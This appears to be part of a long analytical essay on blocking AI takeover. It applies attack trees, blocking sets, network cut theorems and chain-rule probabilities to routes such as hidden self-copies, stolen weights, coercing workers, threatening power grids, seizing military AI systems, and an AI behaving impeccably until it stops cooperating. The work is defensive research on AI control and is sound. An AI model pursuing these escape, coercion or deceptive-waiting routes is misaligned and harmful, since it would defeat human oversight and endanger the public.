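An AI system can avoid the need for its own machinery by leaving humans alive and making them do the work. If it could credibly threaten electricians, for example, it would not have to build robots to replace them. Karnofsky counts enslavement and forcible containment as defeat, as well as death.

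The threat need not involve physical weapons either. Dubber and Lazar argue that states have good reason to build AI systems that attack electricity, fuel and water supplies through computer networks, because a state can coerce others by threatening to cut off these services. Software of this kind can copy itself and strike without fuel or ammunition. Dubber and Lazar are worried about catastrophic damage, which falls far short of a takeover. A population without electricity may still have an army, and it can repair power stations or run some services by hand. Dubber and Lazar recommend preparing manual backups for this reason.

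So an AI must control either machinery or people if its power is to last. Keeping AI systems away from robots and factories would block the route in AI 2027 and make any takeover that exterminated humans much harder, but it would not block a takeover that kept humans working.

### The more certain the stage, the harder it is to block

As with a burglar's way into a house, each of these three candidates is close to indispensable only if described so broadly that no single measure prevents it. The same is true of the AI's need for somewhere to run:

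| Description of the stage | Is it on every route? | What would block it? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI gets what it needs to operate | Yes | No single measure |
| The AI runs on computers that humans can't or won't switch off | Almost certainly | Different measures for escaped systems, captured governments and fooled companies |
| The AI copies itself from its developer's network to rented servers | Only if it escapes in this way | Limits on what can leave the network, and checks on customers who rent servers |

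The three rows are easy to confuse because they could all describe the same event. For example, an excellent way of preventing theft of the weights deals only with the stage in the third row. Somebody might wrongly conclude that it makes takeover impossible, on the grounds that an AI must have computers it can rely on. That premise is correct, but it is about the stage in the second row.

Even a detailed account of an AI takeover may cover only one route. Dubber and Lazar complain that most accounts of losing control over AI try to show that a catastrophe is conceivable and give little guidance about what to do. They instead take one kind of system, a military AI agent that carries out cyberattacks, through the seven phases of Lockheed Martin's kill chain, and work through an example in which the agent disrupts an election. A defender could do a lot with that much detail, but very little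 of it would help against an AI that behaved impeccably until its owners had put it in charge of everything.

A stage can be both unavoidable and easy to block only if every way of completing it depends on the same scarce thing. Nuclear weapons come close to meeting this condition. Bomb designs vary, but they all need uranium or plutonium of a kind that is difficult to make, so inspectors can watch the material without knowing the design. People who hope for a choke point in AI takeover usually think computing hardware could play a similar role.

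### Large-scale computing

Every AI system needs hardware to run on, whatever its aims and whoever helps it. The chips that advanced systems use are expensive, come from very few factories and are mostly housed in enormous buildings. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI computing power in August 2027, all American companies together have 70%, and China has 10%, with more than half of China's share at a single site. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes over 80% of America's AI chips in the scenario. Large data centres are hard to miss, both in the scenario and in reality.

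Bollinger and colleagues provide more recent support, arguing that the abilities of AI systems depend increasingly on *inference*, the computing a model does while it works, and less on the computing used to train it. An agent that relies on heavy inference has to keep sending requests to a data centre for as long as it operates, so it can't steal a model once and then disappear. A small number of cloud companies handle these requests for the most capable models, and Bollinger and colleagues call these companies the most reliable structural point of detection currently available.

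This is the best candidate of the four, but it has several weaknesses. Bollinger and colleagues go too far when they say that every step of a capable agent's reasoning must pass through these companies, since they also discuss agents that run entirely on their owner's hardware. They acknowledge that outsiders can see less as agents move from the cloud to local machines, and they think the opportunity for detection may be closing.

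The cloud companies would also have to recognise a rogue agent among their paying customers. A customer can currently buy inference under a false name, and the companies that can see the traffic are not the ones looking for signs of lost control. A company that noticed something odd would then have to cut the customer off, and every other company would have to do the same.

Running a system takes much less computing than training it, so limits on computing may constrain developers more than an AI that already exists. By Karnofsky's figures, if humans shut down 99.9% of the computing that could run 300 million copies, the rest could still run 300,000. Those copies might find ways to run more of themselves on the same hardware.

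But 300,000 AIs of human ability, with no property and the whole world looking for them, are in a far worse position than 300 million. Karnofsky's argument depends on very large numbers, and to get back to them the AIs would need more hardware, most of which would still belong to people who were now on their guard. Scarce hardware therefore limits how fast an escaped system can grow, even if it can't prevent the system from surviving. That limit could be decisive against a system of roughly human ability, but it would matter less against one that could do great damage with a few thousand copies.

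Scarcity of hardware makes no difference to a system that stays inside. OpenBrain's AI runs on the largest computers in the country, and everyone knows where they are. Humans could stop it by cutting the power, but only if they wanted to, and by then their army and much of their economy would rely on it. Every route to takeover may well require computing, but a defender would need two different measures to block it: control over who can obtain hardware, and a government that is willing and able to switch off systems it has come to depend on.

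### When there is no sequence

An AI takeover may not happen in stages. Bollinger and colleagues compared three frameworks that security analysts use to study attackers, and concluded that the kill chain was the least suitable for AI systems that nobody controls, because it assumes a sequence that autonomous AI will not necessarily follow. One of their interviewees, who uses digital evidence to investigate human rights abuses, said that AI behaviour might be "scattered" and not resemble a recognisable campaign. Another suggested that the first rogue systems might behave strangely or irrationally, repeating patterns from their training data instead of carrying out an efficient plan.

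These are opinions about a kind of event the interviewees had not seen, and they mainly concern detection. An analyst who expects an AI to acquire money before servers, and servers before weapons, may not recognise the same activities in a different order.

A lack of sequence, like reordering, does less harm to the argument that breaking one link is enough, and for the same reason. But it leaves the defender less time. Thousands of copies of an AI could work on every stage at once, and Bollinger and colleagues think an AI could acquire resources in hours where a human campaign would take weeks. A defender who planned to catch the attack at an early stage, and to use the later stages as a fallback, might find that those stages had already happened.

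Gradual loss of control is a more serious problem for the kill chain, because it may involve no attack. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) reviews how people have described losing control of AI. The loss can be *active*, where the AI undermines human control, or *passive*, where people stop exercising meaningful oversight. It can happen suddenly or build up over years. One version is "gradual disempowerment", the theory that as AI systems outperform humans in one role after another, the economy and the government will depend less on people and become less responsive to them.

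Bollinger and colleagues describe how this might begin in a single office. An AI agent proves useful, so its operators check its work less carefully. They lose track of what it has done and slowly hand over decisions they never meant to give up. Bollinger and colleagues cite reports that officers using an AI-assisted targeting system in wartime sometimes approved its suggestions in as little as twenty seconds. The officers were involved in each of these decisions but hardly exercised control over them.

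When people hand power to AI themselves, there is no link to break, because nobody is trying to get past a defence. A defender could perfectly guard weights, servers, factories and potential accomplices and never see an attempt on any of them. If people gave up their power knowingly, this would not be a takeover in the sense used here, because they would have granted it, though they might be just as unable to take it back. If they gave it up without noticing, it is hard to say whether they granted it. An AI following Karnofsky's do-nothing strategy would look exactly like a harmless one during this process, until it stopped cooperating.

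Barrett and colleagues prefer a method from safety engineering that treats accidents as failures of control. To keep control of an AI system, people need to get information about what it is doing, interpret that information correctly, decide sensibly how to respond, and be able to act in time. They can lose control even if every part of this arrangement works as designed. Barrett and colleagues have applied the method only to fairly simple cases, without multiple AI agents or self-improving systems, and they leave open whether it would work for an AI far more capable than humans.

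In this approach, humans are the ones who must succeed at every step, because they need to see, understand, decide and act to stay in control. The defence ministry in Bollinger and colleagues' story could have perfect information about its supply system and clearly decide to replace it, but still be stuck if nobody else knew how to get ammunition to the front.

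## Alternative routes and the smallest set of measures that blocks them all

A takeover might require a certain stage without requiring any particular way of completing it. For example, an AI system that needs money could earn it or steal it, so it could still earn money if a defender made theft impossible. To stop the AI, the defender has to find a set of measures that together block every route. An attack tree can be used to find such a set exactly if the tree is complete.

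### Minimal attacks and blocking sets

*Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) uses the example of a thief who wants somebody's PIN code. He can steal a notebook that contains it, OR he can intercept the owner's transactions AND break the weak encryption that protects them. Stealing, intercepting and decrypting are the attack tree's three *basic steps*, meaning actions that the analyst does not divide further.

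They define what such a tree means with a *structure function*. Take any set S of basic steps that the attacker completes. For each item v in the tree, f(v, S) equals 1 if those steps achieve v, and 0 if they don't:

- If v is a basic step, f(v, S) = 1 when S contains v.
- If v is an OR goal, f(v, S) = 1 when at least one of the items directly beneath v has the value 1.
- If v is an AND goal, f(v, S) = 1 when all of the items directly beneath v have the value 1.

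The attack succeeds if the goal at the top of the tree has the value 1. Five sets of steps get the thief the PIN. He can intercept and decrypt without stealing anything, or he can steal the notebook, either alone or along with one or both of the other steps. A *minimal attack* is a set of steps that reaches the goal but would fail if the attacker left out any one of them. The two minimal attacks in this tree are stealing the notebook alone and intercepting plus decrypting. Adding a step never makes a successful attack fail, so the defender can work out every successful combination from the list of minimal attacks.

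A *blocking set* is a set of steps that leaves the attacker no route if the defender prevents them all. It must contain at least one step from every minimal attack. In this example, the defender must protect the notebook and prevent either the interception or the decryption. To test a proposed set, the defender can assume that the attacker completes every step outside it and none inside it, then evaluate the structure function once. If the top goal has the value 0, the set blocks every route.

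A choke point is a blocking set with one member. The PIN tree has none, because its two minimal attacks have no step in common. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues also draw a tree for a pickpocket, who can succeed through quick fingers or a well-timed traffic accident. He has to walk up to the victim in both cases, so that step is a choke point.

The phrase "cut set" causes confusion here. Engineers who draw fault trees use it for a set of failures that together cause the accident, so their minimal cut set corresponds to a minimal attack. Mathematicians who study networks use "cut" for a set of points or links whose removal separates the start from the finish, which is a blocking set. A reader who confuses the two could mistake a list of the attacker's routes for a list of ways to block them.

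### What a defender gains by making one option harder

A defender often can't make a step impossible, only more expensive. The attacker has to pay for every part of an AND goal, so he adds those costs together, but he can choose the cheapest alternative under an OR goal. Schneier applies these two rules to his safe, again with made-up figures. For a burglar without special equipment, the cheapest attack is to bribe the person who knows the combination, which costs $20,000. Suppose the owner pays that person more, so that a bribe would cost $80,000. The cheapest attack then costs only $60,000, because the burglar gives up on bribery and threatens the person instead. (Schneier presumes that the money would go on hiring thugs.)

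The owner has raised the price of a bribe by $60,000 but the cost of the burglary by only $40,000. Even if a bribe cost a million dollars, the burglary would still cost $60,000. Making the cheapest route harder can never gain the defender more than the difference in cost between it and the next cheapest. A burglar who owns cutting equipment might not be affected at all.

Schneier found the same problem in discussions of PGP, an email encryption program. People worried about the length of its keys, although an intruder could read their messages much more easily by recording what they typed. He compares lengthening the key to putting an enormous stake in the ground and hoping the enemy runs into it, when a lower fence around the whole target would protect it better.

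Prices also help a defender to ignore parts of the tree. If a safe contains $100,000, its owner needn't worry about attacks that cost more than that, and somebody who fears only bored graduate students can usually leave out blackmail. Prices help much less against an AI takeover, because control over humanity would be worth almost any expense to a system that wanted it. A defender can ignore only the steps that the AI lacks the resources or ability to carry out. The threat of prison, which makes many routes unattractive to human criminals, may not deter it.

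### A toy tree for an AI takeover

Suppose that an AI needs three things to take over: copies of itself that humans don't control, resources, and leverage over the people who could stop it. It has a few ways of getting each:

| Stage | Options |
|---|---|
| A. Copies beyond human control | A1: hidden copies on its developer's own computers |
| | A2: copies on computers elsewhere |
| B. Resources | B1: income from a business run by human helpers |
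| | B2: stolen money |
| C. Leverage | C1: control of the AI systems that its developer supplies to the army |
| | C2: a credible threat to the electricity supply |
| | C3: the protection of a foreign government |

To reach its goal, the AI must complete stages A, B and C, and it needs only one option for each, so there are 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 minimal attacks. None of the seven options is a choke point. For instance, if the defender makes it impossible to steal money, six attacks remain.

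The defender can block the tree by closing both options at A, both at B, or all three at C. Any set of measures that works must include one of these sets, because if at least one option remains at every stage, the AI can combine what remains. If he closes one option at each stage, such as A2, B1 and C3, he eliminates ten of the twelve routes, but the AI can still use the other two. Closing only A1 and A2 would block all twelve.

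The smallest blocking sets have no redundancy, however. If the defender closes only A1 and A2, and the AI finds a way past the measure at A2, six routes reopen. To survive the failure of any one measure, the defender would have to close at least two options on every route. In this tree that takes four measures, for example both at A and both at B.

An AI with hidden copies inside its developer might need no resources of its own to gain control of the army's systems, since the developer pays for the computers and the army has already connected them. This bypass needs only A1 and C1. Two of the original twelve routes combined A1 and C1 with a source of money, so they are no longer minimal. The bypass replaces them, which leaves 11 minimal attacks: the bypass, four others that use A1, and six that use A2.

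The tree now has fewer minimal attacks, but it is harder to block. Closing both options at B used to block every route, but now it leaves the bypass open, so the defender also has to close A1 or C1. The pair at A is the only remaining set of two measures that blocks every route. Counting routes is therefore a poor way to judge how safe a system is.

A defender could easily miss the bypass because it is a way of doing without money. If he lists other ways the AI might get money, he may think of gifts, loans or gambling, but not the bypass. To break a stage, he has to close every option at that stage and every way around it.

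### Adding up the defender's costs

The defender's costs follow the attacker's two rules in reverse, because he needs to stop only one part of an AND goal but every alternative under an OR goal:

| | AND goal | OR goal |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's cost of achieving it | Sum of the parts | Cheapest alternative |
| Defender's cost of blocking it | Cheapest part to block | Sum of the alternatives |

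Suppose that, in the toy tree without the bypass, the two options at A cost 50 each to close, the two at B cost 10 and 200, and the three at C cost 20, 20 and 30. Blocking A then costs 100, blocking B costs 210 and blocking C costs 70. The defender should therefore close the three options at C, even though blocking A or B would take only two measures. Closing only the cheaper option at B would block nothing, because the other would remain open.

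These rules are reliable only if no step appears in the tree more than once. Mauw and Oostdijk use the defender's version as an example of a calculation that seems sensible but can give different answers for two trees that describe the same attacks. In the toy tree, if every option costs 1 to close, the rules give a blocking cost of 2. But if an analyst writes the same tree as a list of its twelve routes joined by OR, the rules add 1 for each route and give 12. The correct answer is still 2, because closing A1 blocks six routes at once and its cost should be counted only once.

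The bypass causes the same problem because A1 and C1 appear in both the main part of the tree and the shortcut. The rules give 2 for the main part plus 1 for the shortcut, a total of 3, but closing just A1 and A2 blocks every route. For the pickpocket, the rules give 2 instead of 1 because they double-count walking up to the victim.

Shared steps can make us overestimate the attacker's effort as well as the defender's. If an AI needs the same password for two parts of its plan, adding up the effort for each part counts the work of getting the password twice. Overestimating the attacker's effort is more dangerous, because a defender may then decide that an attack is too hard to worry about.

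A single measure that defenders pay for can also block several steps, while some steps have no measure that blocks them. *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes* (Copae, Soltani and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) adds countermeasures to the attack tree. In its example, a thief who wants somebody's data needs both the user's login details and a decryption key. There are four ways to get the login details. Regular software updates prevent two of them and staff training prevents a third, but no measure in the tree prevents the fourth, which is blackmailing the user. The defender could therefore buy every available measure for protecting login details without blocking the attack, whereas a single measure that kept the thief from getting the key would block it.

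The thief can also disable the software updates by attacking a different part of the system, which reopens two of the four ways in. Before counting a step as closed, a defender has to check whether the attacker can reopen it.

### Routes through a network

Many attackers move through a network from one computer to the next, so a map of their possible paths can be more useful than a tree. In 1927, the Austrian mathematician Karl Menger published a theorem that applies to such maps. If no single link connects the start directly to the target, the smallest number of intermediate points a defender must remove to cut every path equals the largest number of paths that share no intermediate points.

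If there are three completely separate paths, the defender has to remove at least one point from each. More surprisingly, if there are no more than three separate paths, removing three well-chosen points always blocks every path, however many overlapping ones there are. In particular, a network with no two separate paths through it has a choke point, a single point whose removal blocks every path. A defender can check for one by trying to draw two separate paths, and if he can prove that this is impossible, he knows there is a choke point to find.

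The theorem doesn't hold for every kind of attack. For example, suppose a vault opens with any two of three keys. Any two routes share a key, so no two are separate. But a thief who can't get one key can use the other two, so there is no single choke point and the defender has to protect two keys.

Security analysts face this difficulty because one measure can affect many points on the map. An *attack graph* shows every sequence of moves that gets an intruder to his goal. Teams used to draw these graphs by hand, which was impractical for more than about a hundred points. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing, 2002) produced them with a *model checker*, a program that tests whether a system can ever break a given rule. The program was given a description of a network and a rule such as "the intruder never gains full control of the database computer". Each way of breaking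 the rule is an attack. An ordinary model checker stops after finding one, so the researchers modified theirs to find them all.

They then looked for the smallest set of security measures that would make the network safe. This is equivalent to a problem called *minimum hitting set*, which is to choose as few items as possible so that every set in a collection contains at least one of them. Here the sets are the attacks. Jha and colleagues had shown in an earlier paper that finding the smallest set of an intruder's actions to prevent is *NP-complete*. No known method reliably solves such problems quickly as they grow, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

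Jha and colleagues therefore offer a *greedy* method, which adds the measure that looks most useful at each step and comes with a guarantee about how far its answer can fall short of the best one. It can still select more measures than necessary. Suppose there are six routes, and measure X blocks routes 1 to 3, Y blocks 4 to 6, and Z blocks 2 to 5. If the method starts with the measure that blocks the most routes, it selects Z. It then has to add X to block route 1 and Y to block route 6, for a total of three measures, although X and Y alone would have blocked all six routes.

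Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues proved that finding the smallest attack is also hard when a tree contains shared steps. This does little to protect the defender, because an attacker can use any attack that works, even if it isn't the smallest.

For an AI takeover, the difficulty of the calculation is probably a minor concern, much less important than whether experts have drawn the right tree. A tree that experts could discuss and agree on is unlikely to have more than a few hundred items, and Copae and colleagues' methods handled randomly generated trees of up to 325 items.

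### When the defender can only make spot checks

Closing every option in a blocking set may be too expensive or interfere with legitimate work, so a defender might have to inspect a few places at a time. *Cut-The-Rope*, by Rass, König and Panaousis, models this situation as a game. An intruder is already in the network, but the defender doesn't know where. As the intruder moves towards a target, he leaves a backdoor at each point so that he can return the same way. These backdoors are his rope. The defender checks and cleans one point at regular intervals, such as once per shift, while the intruder can move at any time and advances a random number of steps between checks.

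If the defender checks a point that the intruder has already passed, the check sends the intruder back to just before that point. A check further ahead achieves nothing, because the intruder studies the current state of the network before each move. After a setback, the intruder may also switch to an easier route. The defender tries to minimise the chance that the intruder reaches the target, regardless of how long the intruder spends elsewhere. Rass and colleagues explain this objective with the example of a nuclear power station's cooling system, where an intruder could do enormous damage in a short time.

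*Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), a doctoral thesis, shows that a defender who can check anywhere except the start and the target should guard a smallest cut, which is a smallest set of points that blocks every route. A simpler game helps explain why. The attacker chooses one complete route, the defender chooses one point to check, and the attacker loses if that point is on the route. Suppose the smallest cut has three points. If the defender picks one of them at random, he wins at least a third of the time, because every route passes through at least one. By Menger's theorem, there are also three routes that share no points except the start and the target. If the attacker picks one of those at random, the defender can't win more than a third of the time, because no single check covers more than one of them.

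A defender who can guard only one point would win every time if all routes passed through it, but one time in ten if there were ten points to guard. The number of separate routes therefore matters even to a defender who cannot close them all. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) applies the full game to AI that guides attackers and defenders.

### The tree of a real campaign

Operation Wocao was a spying campaign against governments and companies in at least nine countries, probably by a group based in China. *How hard can it be?* (Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, 2024) builds an attack tree for the campaign from MITRE's records and a published technical report.

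The first part of the tree, getting into the victim's network, has three minimal attacks. The intruders could exploit either of two flaws in a certain kind of server software, or they could obtain a valid password and use it to connect from outside. To block this stage, a defender has to prevent at least three steps: the exploitation of each flaw, and either the theft of the password or the connection. A company that patched both flaws would still have been open to anyone with a stolen password.

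Nicoletti and colleagues found that two later stages, avoiding detection and collecting passwords, supported almost everything else the intruders did inside the network. Shared stages like these are the natural place to look for a choke point, but both are broad. The tree lists many ways of collecting passwords, and a defender would have to deal with all of them. Defenders can therefore use the shared stages to decide where to concentrate, but neither stage is a single weakness they can fix.

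The records also don't fully determine the tree's structure. Nicoletti and colleagues give an invented example in which intruders used four techniques, two of which were different kinds of deceptive email. One analyst could draw a tree in which all four were necessary, while another could draw one in which only one of the two kinds of email was needed. Both trees fit the record, but stopping one kind of email would stop the attack only if the first tree is correct.

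The record of an intrusion doesn't show what the intruders would have done if their methods had failed. The three ways into the network in the Wocao tree are the ones that investigators found. If a defender had closed all three, the group might have given up, or it might have used a fourth that appears in no report because the group never needed it.

### Trees of AI catastrophe

Researchers who draw trees for an AI catastrophe have even less evidence than this. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum, 2017) presents a fault tree for a system far more intelligent than humans, focusing on systems that reach that level by repeatedly improving themselves. The tree combines conditions about the AI with conditions about the people who develop and manage it. It also includes measures that might reduce the risk, to show which branch each one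 affects.

This tree is useful for comparing proposals. Anyone who recommends a safeguard has to say where in the tree it acts, and others can then check the branches beside it. But Barrett and Baum based the tree on what others had published about the risk, so it includes only the routes those writers had thought of by then. It also concentrates on one way such a system might arise, self-improvement, and blocking that would do nothing about a system that became dangerous without it.

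Kaj Sotala put more emphasis on the alternatives in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, a 2018 book chapter. "Disjunctive" means joined by OR, and he argues that things could go wrong in many ways, any one of which could lead to disaster. He considers several ways an AI could become dangerously capable, several ways it could become independent of human control, and different degrees of advantage over humans it might need. An AI might escape, its operators might release it deliberately, or it might remain confined and still end up in control because people followed its advice.

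Sotala's argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks a takeover is improbable merely because many things would have to go right for the AI. Each requirement may have several alternatives, which makes it easier to meet. But an AI would still need both capability and independence to be a threat. His categories resemble the stages of the toy tree, with ORs inside them and ANDs between them. A defender could therefore still block the whole tree at one stage by closing every alternative there, but preventing escape would close only one of the routes to independence.

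### Routes that nobody thought of

A blocking set is guaranteed to block only the attacks in the tree it was derived from. Schneier advises writing down every attack one can think of, giving the tree to somebody else to extend, and repeating this for months if necessary, but he admits that there is always a chance of having forgotten an attack. Automation doesn't remove the problem. Jha and colleagues prove that their graphs contain every attack that is possible in their description of the network, but the graphs will miss any attack that the description doesn't allow for.

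*DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* notes that trees let different experts work on different branches at the same time. This might help with a takeover tree, which would need expertise in banking, data centres, armies and persuasion, because few people understand all four. But a bypass often runs between branches, as it does in the toy tree, so the expert on money and the expert on military systems might each do excellent work without noticing it.

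Leaving out an alternative is more dangerous than leaving out something the attacker needs. The defender may believe that he has blocked every route when he has not, whereas a missing requirement only hides an opportunity to stop the attacker and leaves the defender no less safe than he thinks. The danger also depends on the stage at which the alternative is missing. If a defender has closed both options at stage A of the toy tree, a new way for the AI to get money does him no harm, because the AI still has no copies beyond human control, but a third way of running such copies would defeat him. He might therefore do better to block the stage where he is most confident that his list of alternatives is complete, even if another stage would be easier to block.

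Confidence that an attack tree includes every route is hardest to justify against an attacker who plans better than the defender. A burglar and a locksmith know roughly the same tricks, but an AI more capable than the people who drew the tree would probably think of routes they had missed, and it would need only one. The defenders could ask other AI systems to help extend the tree, but would then have to trust those systems to report what they found.

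A defender doesn't need a complete list of routes if he can find a choke point, a limit that applies to every route, including the ones he hasn't imagined. Inspectors keep track of a country's uranium and plutonium because every route to a nuclear weapon requires one or the other. Similarly, a company that requires two people to approve every payment doesn't need a catalogue of frauds, because any fraudulent payment would still have to get the second approval somehow.

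Choke points still rest on assumptions. A vault with one door has a choke point only if nobody can get through the walls. But that is a specific claim that an engineer can test, whereas there is no test for whether a list of routes is complete. Replacing the list with a few such claims is real progress, particularly against an attacker who can think of routes the defender would miss.

Institutional limits are weaker than physical ones. An AI that needs a second person's approval could deceive that person, threaten him, or persuade the company to drop the rule, so there are several ways around what looks like a single barrier. A physical limit doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. An AI can't run on a computer that has no electricity, for example. But cutting the power to one computer doesn't stop an AI that is also running on another, and the AI could persuade the people who control the power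 to leave it on.

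## How much an imperfect barrier at one stage lowers the chance of success

Few barriers close a stage completely. A bank that checks its customers' identities will catch some false names and miss others, so an AI system that needs an account is less likely to get one but still might. How much this lowers the AI's overall chance of success depends on the other stages, and on how well success at one stage predicts success at the next.

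### Multiplying along the chain

The *chain rule* of probability gives the attacker's chance of completing every stage. For three stages it is:

P(all three) = P(first) × P(second, given the first) × P(third, given the first two)

P is a probability between 0 (impossible) and 1 (certain), and each further stage adds another factor. The rule is exact, even if the stages influence one another, as long as each factor is the chance that an attacker who has passed the earlier stages will pass that one too.

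Suppose an AI must complete seven stages and has a 0.9 chance of completing each, whatever happened before. Its chance of completing all seven is 0.9^7, or about 0.48. If a defender cuts its chance at one stage to 0.1, the total falls to 0.9^6 × 0.1, or about 0.053. To reach the same total by lowering its chance equally at every stage, the defender would have to cut each to about 0.66.

If the stages are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chances at the others, cutting the attacker's chance at any stage by a given factor cuts its total chance by the same factor. Lowering 0.9 to 0.1 divides the total by nine at any point in the chain. The defender may still prefer to target an early stage, because an attacker that fails late keeps whatever it has gained so far. Taking off a given number of percentage points, however, lowers the total more at a stage that is already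 hard. If an attacker has a 0.9 chance at one stage and 0.2 at another, its total is 0.18. Taking 0.1 off the easy stage lowers this to 0.16, while taking 0.1 off the hard stage lowers it to 0.09.

The overall chance of success can never be higher than the chance at any single stage. An AI with a 0.1 chance of passing one stage will succeed at most one time in ten, even if it is certain to pass all the others. A defender who is sure of one strong barrier therefore doesn't need to know much about the rest of the chain. But a one-in-ten risk of AI takeover would still be appalling, and that figure covers only a single attempt.

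### When the attacker's skill is unknown

In practice, success at one stage is evidence of how strong the attacker is. Suppose a defender thinks an AI is equally likely to be strong, with a 0.95 chance of success at each stage, or weak, with a 0.45 chance. If he uses the average, 0.7, for all seven stages, he gets an overall chance of 0.7^7, or about 0.08.

The correct method is to calculate the probability of completing all seven stages for each kind of attacker, then average the results. That probability is about 0.70 for a strong attacker and about 0.004 for a weak one. The average is 0.35, more than four times the naive answer.

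The naive calculation goes wrong because weak attackers drop out along the way, so those who reach the later stages are mostly strong:

| Stage | Chance that an attacker who gets this far is strong | Chance of passing the stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.70 |
| 2 | 68% | 0.79 |
| 3 | 82% | 0.86 |
| 4 | 90% | 0.90 |
| 5 | 95% | 0.93 |
| 6 | 98% | 0.94 |
| 7 | 99% | 0.94 |

Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives 0.35. The chain rule still works, but the defender has to use each of them instead of repeating the first.

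How much a barrier helps also depends on attackers' hidden skill. A barrier that stopped every weak attacker at the first stage, but no strong ones, would cut the share of attackers who pass that stage from 70% to about 48%. The overall chance of success would fall only from 0.351 to 0.349, because nearly all the weak attackers would have failed later anyway. A barrier that halved strong attackers' chance of passing any one stage would roughly halve the overall chance of success. A defender therefore learns little from the number of attackers a barrier stops without also knowing how capable they were.

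Success at one stage can also make the next one harder. For example, an AI that steals a large sum may alert the banks and the police, and multiplying its ordinary chances at each stage would then overstate its overall chance of success. But when the main uncertainty is how capable the attacker is, the same calculation gives too low a figure.

### A sevenfold gap between two estimates

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common standard for AI companies to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. It estimates the harm from cyberattacks by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance that each succeeds and the damage from each success. It gives two figures for the chance that an attacker takes over a company's network, and hidden skill may partly explain why they differ.

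They get the first by multiplying estimates for eight phases:

| Phase | Chance of success, given the earlier phases |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 1.00 |
| Getting into the network | 0.60 |
| Running malicious code | 0.50 |
| Gaining greater privileges | 0.70 |
| Moving to other computers | 0.65 |
| Collecting data | 0.90 |
| Sending the data out | 0.85 |
| Causing damage or making money | 0.80 |
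| **All eight** | **0.084** |

The second figure, 0.60, is a measurement. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten runs.

Anterola and colleagues estimate harm with a success probability of 0.60 and use the table only to illustrate the method. They assume that AI would add 5,000 attempts a year at ransomware or network takeover against large companies, and that each success would cause $4 million of damage. The added damage comes to $12 billion a year at 0.60, but would be about $1.7 billion at 0.084.

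They describe the gap as an open modelling question and give one likely reason for it. They borrowed the phase estimates from a study of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, where the difficult phases differ from those in the simulated attack. When they varied the estimates for the simulated attack's two hardest phases, the overall chance of success ranged from 0.05 to 0.12. This test kept the attacker's way in fixed, but even if getting in were certain and both phases were at the top of their range, the overall chance would be only about 0.19. The borrowed estimates for these phases therefore can't account for the whole gap.

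Hidden skill could account for more of it. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore correlation between phases and don't adjust the estimates for the attacker's skill. Their estimates for the seven uncertain phases give the same overall chance as about 0.70 at each phase, which is also the average in the example of strong and weak attackers. To have a 0.60 chance of getting through all seven, an attacker would need about 0.93 at each, which is plausible for a model that is good at the whole task.

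Luck probably isn't the main explanation. Ten runs is a small sample, and an earlier evaluation of the same model found three successes in ten. But the 95% confidence interval for six successes in ten runs is about 0.26 to 0.88, and even the lower end is about three times 0.084. Test conditions also matter, because models complete more of the simulated attack when testers allow them more computing.

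The two figures involve different attackers, goals and conditions, so it is hard to agree with Anterola and colleagues that they estimate the same quantity. The measurement is better read as evidence of what Mythos Preview could do in that test. Neither figure reliably estimates how often real attacks would succeed, and Anterola and colleagues warn against using their provisional numbers to decide whether to release a model.

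One proposal for biological weapons is to estimate the chance of success at each stage separately for each type of attacker. A team that gets through one difficult laboratory stage probably has skills that help with the next, and a single estimate for all attackers wouldn't account for this.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, called a more general version of this mistake the *multiple-stage fallacy*. Someone lists many stages that must all happen before an event, gives each a moderate probability, multiplies them, and concludes that the event is very unlikely.

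*Multiple stage fallacy*, a page on the AI safety website Alignment Forum, illustrates the fallacy with a forecast by the American statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican presidential candidate. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each, or at most 2% overall. By late March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied at most a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets, where people bet on events, put it at 75%.

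Silver may still have been right that the nomination was improbable in advance. If his figures for the first four stages were correct, raising the combined chance of passing the remaining stages from 25% to 75% brings the total to only about 5%. His clearer error was assuming that a candidate who had already passed four stages would still have no better than an even chance at each remaining one.

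Yudkowsky describes three errors people make when they estimate the chance of an outcome by multiplying the probabilities of its stages. First, they may use each stage's ordinary probability instead of its probability given that the earlier stages succeeded. Even those who know the rule tend to adjust too little, because imagining a surprising success changes their minds less than seeing one. Second, they may overlook alternative routes that make a stage unnecessary. Third, they tend to avoid very high probabilities, so listing enough stages can make almost anything look unlikely. Ten stages at 0.8 each, for instance, give an overall probability of about 0.11. He concluded that people should give up the method.

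One of his examples was the programmer and blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that *cryonics* would work, meaning that doctors could one day revive people frozen after death. Kaufman points out in his reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), that he had used conditional probabilities and knew of only one serious route to revival. He agrees that it is hard to imagine the earlier stages having succeeded, and counts this as a reason to take such estimates less seriously. But he thinks breaking a forecast into steps is generally useful because it makes people consider what each step involves. Businesses do this when they estimate how many people who see an advertisement will buy something, and Kaufman says the results are much better than a single guess.

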